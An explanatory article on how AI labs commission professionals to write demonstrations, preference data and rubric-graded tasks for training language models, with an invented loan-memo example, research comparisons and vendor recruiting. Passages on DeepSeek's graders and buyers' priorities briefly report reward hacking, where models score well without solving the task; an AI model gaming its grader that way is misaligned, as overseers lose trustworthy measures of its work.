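# Expert-written tasks for training language models by reinforcement learning: recruiting, paying and checking the professionals who write them

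## What expert-written tasks are and how models learn from them

Expert-written tasks are pieces of professional work that AI developers commission to train language models. A lawyer, doctor, banker or engineer, usually working as a contractor, writes an instruction like one a colleague might receive, gathers the files the work requires, and states what a good result must contain. Vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit many of these experts and sell their work to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. El Chmouri (2025), citing internal documents and an unnamed source, reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing instructions and building financial models in Excel for OpenAI, in a project code-named Mercury.

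Expert-written tasks are used late in a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next word. It can then continue almost any document in a plausible style, but it hasn't been trained to do what a user asks. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the company's early post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that the model already had, and said it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Developers have since used far more computing power for post-training, and they now expect it to do more than make models follow instructions.

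### An invented example: the loan memo

Suppose a bank has lent money to a company on condition that the company's debt never exceeds 4.0 times its annual earnings. As part of their ordinary work, an analyst at the bank must write a memo on whether the company has broken this limit.

The company owes $420 million. It earned $95 million, but management reports $110 million because it adds back $15 million of costs that it regards as one-off. The loan agreement allows at most $5 million of add-backs.

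| | Management's version | Under the loan agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before add-backs | $95m | $95m |
| Add-backs | $15m | $5m |
| Earnings | $110m | $100m |
| Debt | $420m | $420m |
| Debt divided by earnings | 3.82 | 4.2 |
| Limit of 4.0 | kept | broken |

The arithmetic is simple, but the task requires a credit analyst's knowledge that agreements of this kind often define "earnings" in their own way, and that the definition may be a hundred pages away from the limit. Someone who uses management's figure without checking it gets 3.82 and wrongly reports that the limit has not been breached.

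### Three things the expert can supply

The most obvious thing to ask the expert for is the finished memo. This is called a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. The training program gives the model the brief and the opening of the memo, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word the expert wrote more probable. It does this for every word of the memo and for thousands of other demonstrations. The model learns how a credit memo is written, including where the conclusion goes, how to cite a clause and how much to explain.

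In its plain form, though, the method gives every word the same weight, so the "4.2" that the whole memo depends on counts no more than the "therefore" before it. A memo that used management's earnings throughout might differ from the expert's in only a few places. The model also trains only on the expert's text, so it gets no practice at noticing and fixing its own errors.

The expert could also read two memos written by the model and pick the better one, instead of writing anything. Suppose the first is fluent and well laid out but gives the wrong ratio, 3.82, while the second is clumsy but finds the cap. A careful analyst picks the second, though a hurried one might not. The choice is a piece of preference data. It carries little information because it records which memo the expert preferred but not why, so developers collect thousands of choices and use them to train a separate reward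 model. The reward model gives each memo a score, and it is trained to score the chosen memo above the rejected one. The main model then writes new memos, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model more likely to write memos like those that scored higher.

The main model therefore learns from a prediction of what the expert would have liked. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the vendor Scale AI, warns that such reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. In the loan case, that would favour the well-presented memo with the wrong ratio.

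The third possibility is a graded task: the brief, the files and a grader. A grader is whatever scores an attempt. It can be a program that runs tests, or a comparison with a known answer. For the loan memo a program could look for the number 4.2, but it could not easily tell whether the memo explains the discrepancy with management's figure. So the expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria for this one task that someone can check separately. A short one might require that the memo

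- applies the $5 million cap on add-backs and cites the clause that sets it;
- gives earnings of $100 million under the agreement;
- gives a ratio of 4.2;
- concludes that the borrower has broken the limit;
- explains why management's ratio of 3.82 is wrong.

Another language model, called the judge model, decides whether an attempt meets each criterion. These decisions combine into a score, which in the simplest case is the share of criteria met.

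The model can now learn by reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose it makes sixteen attempts at the loan memo. Twelve take the $110 million at face value and meet none of the criteria. Three find the cap and meet all five, and one finds the cap but doesn't explain management's error, so it meets four of the five. The average score is about 0.24. Training makes the four attempts above that average more likely and the other twelve less likely, with a slightly stronger push for the three complete ones. Over many such tasks, the model can develop a habit of looking up the definition before dividing, even though nobody has written out those steps for it to copy.

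A score for the whole attempt does not identify the step that earned it, so training strengthens the useless detours in a successful memo along with the good move. If all sixteen attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to learn from. Buyers therefore want tasks on which the model fails often but not always, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026.

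A task may also need an environment, which is the set of files, software and tools the model works with. For the loan memo, this might be a folder holding the agreement and the company's accounts, with a search tool and a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain describe more elaborate environments, such as an imitation of Excel in which the model must turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and an imitation of a Bloomberg terminal from which it must retrieve the growth rates of a list of companies. One simulated application can be used for hundreds of tasks. Most mathematics problems need no environment. People in the trade use the word loosely, and some use it to mean the files, task and grader together.

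### Do the experts show the model what to do?

Press reports usually describe this work as showing or teaching. A passage from the journalist Josh Dzieza that Longreads reproduced has a chemist "demonstrating poker and singing for AI", in gigs that last until the machines "successfully mimic" the skill. Vendors talk the same way. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive spoke of poets who "teach the models how to do things once" while explaining why his company can afford to pay them $150 an hour. When the host asked what the poets do, Foody was more specific, saying that a poet might write a rubric, much as an English professor would for a class, along with a desirable response.

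If the poet's response serves as a demonstration, the model learns to mimic it. In reinforcement learning, the model is often never shown the expert's solution, which the grader uses as a reference answer. The analyst who writes the loan rubric, for example, first has to work the case through to get the figures of $100 million and 4.2. Her memo supplies the criteria, or the judge model reads it alongside the attempt. The model in training gets the brief, the files and, afterwards, a score. Gunjal and colleagues used this method for medical and scientific questions. They had a language model turn each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 items, then trained a smaller model on the scores of its own answers.

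*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January 2025 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, showed how far a model can get without copying human solutions. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and, without supervised fine-tuning, trained it on problems in mathematics, code and logic. The score depended only on whether the final answer was right and, to a small extent, on whether the model marked off its reasoning from its answer. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, the share of problems that the model solved at a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left out human solutions because, it argued, imitation caps a model at the level of its examples and keeps it from finding routes that people would not take.

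The result supports them for mathematics, but the model had hardly taught itself from nothing, because pretraining had already exposed it to a great deal of human writing. The reasoning of this version, R1-Zero, was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek brought examples back, starting with several thousand that set a readable, conversational style of reasoning, and then alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

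Experts do sometimes show models how to do a task, then, but it is hard for outsiders to tell when. In *PhD Student / Graduate*, a job advertisement for people with doctorates in the humanities or social sciences, Mercor asks the same contractor to write prompts, correct the model's responses, write "gold" responses where necessary and evaluate outputs. That one job could feed every method described above. According to El Chmouri, the bankers on Project Mercury build a financial model a week and fix whatever a reviewer objects to before the work goes into OpenAI's systems, but a finished spreadsheet could serve equally well as a demonstration or as a reference answer. Even the sellers may not know how their work is used. When Barber and Denain asked a founder whether customers used his company's environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation, he thought the question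 "pretty hard to answer". Developers also combine the two uses by collecting a model's successful attempts and using them later for supervised fine-tuning. The examples being imitated then come from a model, and the expert has contributed the test that picked them out.

### From forty contractors to the professions

The pattern for commercial post-training dates from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning. For a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine model outputs at a time, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. Reinforcement learning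 then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs.

The method worked well enough to become a model for later work. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. But they were judging general helpfulness, which didn't require professional knowledge. OpenAI screened for people who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and one sample prompt in the paper is a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Even on such material, two contractors agreed about which output was better only about 73% of the time.

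Preference ratings are a weaker guide on harder work, because a rater can prefer a wrong answer. Dzieza's article for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, describes growing worry in the industry that training on these ratings was producing chatbots that sounded clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works.

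From 2024, developers built on that exception. In September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME papers, o1 solved 74% of the problems at a single try, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Human raters also strongly preferred the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the approach its now-standard name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the reinforcement learning of the InstructGPT recipe but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer.

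Training next moved to professional work, where ready-made checks were no longer available. Mathematics problems come with answers and much software comes with tests, but a credit memo has neither. Dzieza writes in the beSpacific excerpt that no objective test exists for whether a financial analysis is "good", and that AI companies have collectively paid billions of dollars to professionals of all types to write one. The people Barber and Denain interviewed saw the same shift from the sellers' side. Code and mathematics had started the market and were still the most plentiful, but office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, and building spreadsheets and slides, was among the fastest-growing parts.

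Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checkable answer is a rubric with a single criterion, so training on rubrics includes the older method as a special case. But rubrics bring back a risk that the mathematics tasks had avoided. DeepSeek did not use learned graders on its reasoning problems because, in long training runs, models found ways to score well without solving the problem, a failure known as reward hacking. A judge model with a rubric is also a learned grader, though it has far more specific instructions. The people who build and buy these tasks told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the quality they cared about most.

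## Choosing between demonstrations, preferences and graded tasks

Before a lab hires a credit analyst, it has to decide whether she will write finished memos, choose between memos the model wrote, or build graded tasks. These take different amounts of her time, and each fails in some cases where another would work.

Preferences usually take the least time, because the analyst only has to read two memos carefully enough to see which is worse, although with a long loan agreement that can mean redoing much of the calculation. A demonstration takes as long as the job itself, because she has to write the memo. A graded task tends to take longer still, because she has to work through the case and then write criteria that will work for memos she has never seen. But the lab can keep using a graded task, since the model writes new attempts each time and the rubric scores them all, while a demonstration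 provides only one memo to train on.

It may be cheaper to build a grader from a small number of expert marks with explanations. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the asset manager Vanguard had experts mark about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explain each mark. The team condensed the explanations into a rubric of four criteria, which a judge model applied throughout training. Explaining a mark takes the expert a little more effort than stating a preference, but the resulting rubric can be reused. The team trained and tested on general questions, not financial ones, so it is unclear whether 100 examples would cover what can go wrong in a credit memo.

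### The same adjustment, applied to different text

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a single number, the loss. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *x* is a brief with its files, *y* is the expert's memo, *N* is the number of demonstrations and θ stands for the model's weights. The probability *p* is the model's chance of writing exactly that memo, which is the product of its chances of writing each word after the words before it. Each training step shifts the weights to raise that probability.

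Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of shift, but it uses memos from the model's own attempts and multiplies the shift by a number that depends on the score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r* is the score, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all attempts at the same task. This is the rule in GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below. Practical versions also limit how much one training step can change the model.

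For the sixteen attempts at the loan memo, the multiplier is about 1.84 for each of the three complete memos, 1.36 for the one that met four criteria and −0.57 for each of the twelve failures. Because their multiplier is negative, training makes the failed memos less probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the multiplier is always 1 and the text is always the expert's.

Fine-tuning can therefore make a model write things that it would never have come up with. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what turns up among the attempts, and only when their scores differ. Bansal and colleagues calculate how often pass-or-fail scores leave it with nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the model makes *G* attempts, the chance that they all turn out alike is

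$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 43%. At a success rate of 1% it is 92%, so most of the computing used on very hard tasks is wasted. Partial credit helps because two failed attempts can get different scores. In the Vanguard experiment, attempts at the same question received different scores in 44% of cases with the graded reward and 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward.

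Preference data needs an extra stage before any of this can begin. In the usual form, which *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the reward model *R* learns to maximise

$$\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the chosen memo, *y_l* is the rejected one, and σ turns the gap between their scores into a probability. Only the gap counts. If both memos miss the cap, the analyst still picks one of them, and the reward model learns to give that memo the higher score.

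### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model under one rule and tested it under another to see whether it had learned a skill or only the examples. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right" in the test.

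The researchers began with a round of supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images. They then used equal amounts of computing for either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The figures below are the share of card games solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
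|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

For the loan memo, the rule can change with each loan agreement. One contract caps add-backs at $5 million, another at a tenth of earnings, and a third has no cap. A model that has learned to write "$5 million" will get the other two wrong.

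The fall in navigation is surprisingly large, but the gains from reinforcement learning on the cards are small, and they depended partly on the set-up. During each attempt, a checker told the model what was wrong with its answer and let it try again. Under the changed card rule, the model gained about 6 points with ten rounds of checking but only half a point with one.

Chu and colleagues still needed demonstrations in this experiment. When they skipped the first round of fine-tuning, every run of reinforcement learning on the card game failed. The model rambled, and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had needed no demonstrations, and Chu and colleagues attributed the difference to the starting models. They also found that reinforcement learning could not rescue a model that had been fine-tuned too heavily on demonstrations of one rule.

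Several later papers argue that the experiment was unfair to imitation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) blames the fixed wording of the instructions, which let a model ignore them. When the examples had varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on that paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning.

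Reinforcement learning generates many attempts, so a model trained that way sees far more correct solutions than one that studies a fixed set of examples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, controlled for this difference using models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. When they gave both methods the same number of correct attempts, fine-tuning carried over to new problems much better than before. When they matched the total number of attempts, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, and with examples from a careful mix of sources it did better.

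Memorisation therefore seems to result more from having few, similar examples than from imitation itself. That weakens the case for reinforcement learning as an algorithm, but it weakens the case for graded tasks much less. An analyst who writes memos one at a time cannot produce thousands of correct attempts, so a lab that wants that many still needs a way to recognise correct ones.

### Can reinforcement learning teach something new?

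If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, experts will have to demonstrate everything else. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) say, citing work by Yang Yue and others, that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts amplifies existing behaviour and does not add new abilities.

The dispute is about what "can already do" means. A model that fails a problem once might solve it on the fiftieth try, so researchers often count a problem as within reach if any of many tries succeeds. By that standard, even a large improvement may not bring any new problems within reach. In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate on a number puzzle from 2.0% to 57.7%. But if the untrained model had a 2% chance on every puzzle, 64 tries at each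 would have solved about 73% of them.

Yan and colleagues also tested the point directly by training Llama-3.1-8B on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but on the hard set the training score fell to zero because the model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. This is a practical limit but not necessarily a permanent one, since more attempts or a run of intermediate problems might have allowed the model to start learning.

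It is also unclear whether demonstrations add abilities. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Ten wrong solutions can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so they probably taught it a format for using what it already knew. But the survey also cites work in which fine-tuning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

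A lab buying loan tasks can choose without settling this question, by running its model on a sample of them to see whether it ever succeeds within the number of attempts the lab can run. If it does, the lab can switch to graded tasks. If it doesn't, someone has to demonstrate a solution or break the task into easier ones. The survey reports a similar pattern across models: fine-tuning before reinforcement learning mainly helps weak models and can harm strong ones.

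### Putting demonstrations inside reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both by letting a model practise with an expert's solution as a guide. In much of this work, the "expert" is another model. Yan and colleagues used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Deng and colleagues used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to use demonstrations than about whether human ones are worth buying.

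#### Scoring each step against the expert's

Deng and colleagues, most of them at Google, call their method Supervised Reinforcement Learning. It works on a solution that divides into steps:

1. A program cuts the expert's solution into steps and turns most of them into separate exercises. In each exercise the model sees the task and the expert's earlier steps.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes the next step.
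3. The program compares the model's step with the expert's. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *T* is the combined length of the two texts and *M* is the length of the passages that match. A step in the wrong format scores −1.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that scored well. The private reasoning gets no score, so the model can reach the expert's step in its own way.

The model thus gets useful scores even on problems it could never finish. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard mathematics questions and averaged its results on four competition-level tests. It scored 24.6% before training. Fine-tuning on the full reasoning lowered this to 16.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning left it at 24.5%. The step-by-step method raised it to 27.6%, or 28.3% when followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. For software repair, the method used 5,000 recorded solutions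 cut into 134,000 steps. When told which files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of problems, while a comparable model trained by imitation fixed 8.4%.

However, matching text is a crude way to judge a credit memo. Suppose the expert's step is "divide 420 by 100" and similarity is counted in words. A model that writes "divide 420 by 110" makes the mistake the task is about but scores 0.75, because three of its four words match. The correct answer "take 420 over 100" scores only 0.5. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and they suggest trying other measures of similarity. A different measure seems essential for professional writing.

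#### Adding the expert's solution to the model's attempts

LUFFY, a method by Yan and colleagues, makes a smaller change to reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model makes seven attempts of its own. The training program adds an eighth solution from outside the model and compares all eight scores.

If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average score is 0.125 and the outside solution scores 0.875 above it, so the model mostly imitates that solution. If six of the seven succeed, the outside solution scores only 0.125 above the average and has little influence. The demonstration's influence therefore shrinks as the model improves. Yan and colleagues also give extra weight to words in the outside solution to which the model assigned low probability, because otherwise the model learned mainly the parts it would have written anyway.

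They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and reported an average of 50.1% on six mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning alone reached 45.5%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2%. Several other groups reported that similar mixtures also beat the traditional two stages.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (April 2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of these comparisons used faulty software. Training programs often split a batch of examples into parts to save memory, then add up the adjustments from all the parts. A bug in a widely used program passed on the adjustment from only the first part. A second bug gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the main bug held back only the supervised fine-tuning they were compared with.

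With the bugs fixed, the same fine-tuning scored 52.2%, above LUFFY's published figure, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised the score to 57.0%. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY once themselves, and it scored 46.3%. The gap was far wider on Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. On that model, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7%, compared with 14.4% for LUFFY and 21.5% for the best of the other mixtures. A shortened version of the two-stage method still beat the mixtures on mathematics and used little more than half as much computing as LUFFY.

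Fine-tuning did have a drawback outside mathematics. The corrected fine-tuned model scored 24.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 40.4% Yan and colleagues had reported for reinforcement learning alone. A subsequent round of reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's score to 40.6%. One mixture still scored higher than the two-stage method on the tests outside mathematics, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

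These results appear to contradict those of Deng and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning left their model far worse than before. The two studies used different starting models and tests, and Deng and colleagues had 1,000 examples, compared with about 46,000 in the study where the method succeeded. Tens of thousands of solutions can be collected cheaply from another model, but a lab that pays analysts to write memos is likely to have closer to 1,000 examples. The two-stage method's success with the larger set may not carry over to a small set of human work.

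#### Learning the score from demonstrations alone

Cai and colleagues, working with the AI company Together AI, developed a method called RARO for a situation common in business, where there is plenty of finished work but no way to score new work automatically. A single model plays two roles. As the writer, it answers a question. As the critic, it sees that answer beside an expert's, without being told which is which, and either judges which one the expert wrote or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for being right, and the writer gets one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both improve together, and the critic's verdicts take the place of a grader's scores.

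Their experiments put imitation, a form of preference training, RARO and ordinary reinforcement learning side by side:

| Training | Number puzzle, 1.5-billion-weight model | Mathematics, 7-billion-weight model | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Preference pairs | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
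| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | no checker exists |

The table's comparison is unfair to preferences because no person compared any answers. A program paired each expert answer with one from the model and marked the expert's as better, so the result is weak evidence of how useful a careful analyst's choices would be. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage, because its examples contained the experts' answers without the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the poems, so the last column depends on another model's judgment.

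Even so, a real checker beat the learned critic by almost nine points in mathematics. If an analyst can write a reliable grader, old memos are a poor substitute. A critic might also learn to recognise a bank's house style instead of correct treatment of add-backs, a weakness that reward models share.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) continues in this direction, using a judge that sees one answer at a time and measures to stop the judge from becoming too strong too quickly. Cai and colleagues had tried a critic that also saw one answer at a time, but it did worse, scoring 36.9% against 41.3% on mathematics with their smallest model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which also continues this work, combines human demonstrations with checkable rewards. That combination would suit a loan memo, in which a program can check the ratio but not the explanation.

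#### Fine-tuning where the model keeps failing

A lab may not know which demonstrations it needs until training is under way. *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, uses rubrics to find out. Experts write one reusable list of criteria for each subject, 103 for mathematics and 50 for medicine, rather than a rubric for every question. A language model then picks the criteria relevant to each question and makes them specific. Each criterion keeps its label, so the training program can count how often the model being trained fails it across thousands of questions.

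When a model keeps failing the same criterion at a high rate during reinforcement learning, the program pauses, fine-tunes the model on stored good answers labeled with that criterion, and resumes. In credit work, the criterion might be "takes defined terms from the contract". If a model failed it on loans, leases and bond agreements, the program would briefly fine-tune the model on worked examples that use the contract's defined terms.

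Wang and colleagues compared the stages using Qwen3-8B. They tested mathematics on the 2024 AIME competition and medicine on a 500-question sample of HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with rubrics.

| Training | AIME 2024 | HealthBench sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 45.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.8 | 44.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with rubrics | 41.6 | 50.5 |
| The same, with targeted fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.5 |

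Most of the gain came from scoring the model's own attempts, and the targeted examples added about three points. Those three points may not be due to the targeting. A stronger model wrote the example answers, so they might have helped whenever the model being trained saw them. None of the paper's five sets of comparisons tests this by showing the same answers at random times.

#### A rubric without a judge

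A rubric can also serve as instructions. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* that models scored 31 to 46 points higher on a question when given its rubric first. They then trained each model, without the rubric, to match the word-by-word probabilities of a frozen copy that was given the rubric. The training used no judge model. Across four models, the average gain was 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for reinforcement learning with a judge. With a stronger judge, reinforcement learning sometimes did better.

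The authors work at Scale AI, which sells expert data and benefits if rubrics turn out to have many uses. The result still matters to buyers who don't trust judge models, because a rubric can be useful without one. In the same experiments, rubrics guided the frozen copy better than sample answers the model had written for itself. We can't tell from that comparison how a human expert's answer would have done.

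### What to ask the analyst for

One person Barber and Denain interviewed said demand for supervised fine-tuning had been growing for models that alternate between reasoning and using tools. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good record of the work, so it is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

A founder of an environment company said that labs behind the leaders tended to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than in reinforcement learning. He explained that large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build, while "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix." This is one seller's impression of his customers. It fits the evidence that weaker models gain more from demonstrations, although he didn't give that as the reason.

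The best thing to buy therefore depends on the model and the lab as well as the task. In the invented example, the model found the cap on add-backs in four of sixteen attempts, so it can already learn from its own successes and the lab should ask for graded tasks. The table shows how that advice would change with different test results.

| What the lab finds | What to ask the analyst for | How to train | Main danger |
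|---|---|---|---|
| The model rambles or ignores the memo format | A small set of finished memos, based on varied agreements | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The model copies one contract's definition of earnings into every memo |
| No attempt ever finds the cap | Finished memos that show each step, plus some easier graded tasks | Supervised fine-tuning first, or step-by-step rewards | Text matching rewards 110 in the expert's wording over 100 in other words |
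| Some attempts find the cap | The brief, the files and a rubric | Reinforcement learning | The judge model accepts a memo that states 4.2 without deriving it |
| The model misreads definitions in many kinds of contract | Reusable criteria, and corrected examples for the ones it keeps failing | Reinforcement learning with targeted fine-tuning, as in APTER | The examples fix the wording of the answer but not the reading of the contract |
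| Nearly every memo is correct, but some are hard to follow | Choices between pairs of correct memos, with reasons | A reward model, or a rubric built from the reasons | Training favours polish and length |
| The bank has many old memos but no time to write rubrics | A check that the old memos are right | Supervised fine-tuning, or a learned critic as in RARO | The critic rewards house style |
| The lab has no working system for reinforcement learning | Finished memos with full reasoning, as varied as the budget allows | Supervised fine-tuning | A small set makes the model worse, as 1,000 solutions did in mathematics |

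## Recruiting and vetting the experts

AI labs employ many programmers but few credit analysts, so a lab that wants tasks about loan memos has to recruit analysts from outside. It can pay a vendor to find them, contract with them directly, hire them full-time, or reach them through their current employers. Using a vendor is the best documented of these options, partly because vendors advertise.

### Where labs look

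A vendor mainly offers speed. Filling a job usually takes about 63 days, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. A vendor has already screened thousands of people, so it can staff a project much sooner and close it just as fast. It also handles the contracts, tax forms and payments. In return, it keeps part of what the lab pays. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), citing fundraising documents obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors in the first half of 2026.

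A lab can save the vendor's share by contracting directly with experts, as OpenAI did when it found some of the InstructGPT contractors on Upwork. One fewer company then knows what the lab is working on. But InstructGPT needed only about 40 people, with no particular profession. A lab that wants tax lawyers one month and radiologists the next would need a recruiting department. OpenAI's experts are now "recruited, managed and compensated by third party suppliers", a spokesperson said in El Chmouri's article about the company's banking project.

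Full-time staff offer continuity. Someone who has written two hundred rubrics knows which criteria a judge model tends to misread, and a company loses that knowledge when a contractor leaves. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, says that Handshake AI, the data business of the American student recruiting site Handshake, employs about 800 experts full-time. DeepSeek relies on its own researchers. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), another Chinese report, cites people familiar with the company who say that nine-tenths of these researchers work on data, and that whole teams in Chinese labs may label data while they wait for chips. The drawback of full-time staff is that demand shifts between specialties. According to the same report, a buyer that has received tasks in one branch of law wants a different branch next, which leaves a salaried specialist in the first branch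 with less to do.

The last route is through companies that already employ the experts or hold records of their work. 硅星人 describes Anthropic engineers who go into client firms, map how the staff work and install AI systems. Financial institutions are reluctant to let outsiders in, so Anthropic approaches the leading ones individually, and some agree because they fear falling behind a competitor. Even if no client files are used in training, engineers who have watched credit analysts at work know much better which tasks to commission. Software companies have records of what their users did, and a friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable AI application to stop making products and sell data. Such records can supply a large amount of real work, but they often don't show why an employee made a choice, so a lab still needs experts to explain the choices and write the criteria.

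### One applicant's way in

In his article for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza describes a writer he calls Katya, who went through most of the usual steps at Mercor. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese version of the article.

Katya had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of it. On LinkedIn she saw an advertisement for copywriting work from a company called Crossing Hurdles. The link took her to Mercor, where a page asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still without a job, she received an invitation to apply, looked Mercor up and sat the interview. Melvin was a male voice with no face, and it asked specific questions about her résumé. (Others hear about the work from colleagues, since vendors pay bonuses for referrals.)

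Contrary Research describes the procedure more generally. The interview lasts about 20 minutes, and applicants may retake it up to three times. Some roles first require a written exercise in which the applicant uses a rubric to analyse a model's answers. A pass counts for other suitable projects, so a doctor who has shown she can reason through a diagnosis doesn't have to do so again. Mercor's staff review the interview afterwards, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026).

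For the loan memo, a conversation like this can show whether an applicant knows what an add-back is, but it is a poorer test of whether she would look for the definition a hundred pages away. Mercor seems aware of the problem. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president there, told 硅星人 that it is no longer enough for an engineer to be good at Python, and that the company also has to see how that person gets a customer-management system to work with other tools. Contrary Research argues that Mercor's screening improves as the company learns which recruits did well. This is plausible, but Contrary Research gives no figures for how well interview results predict the quality of the tasks recruits write.

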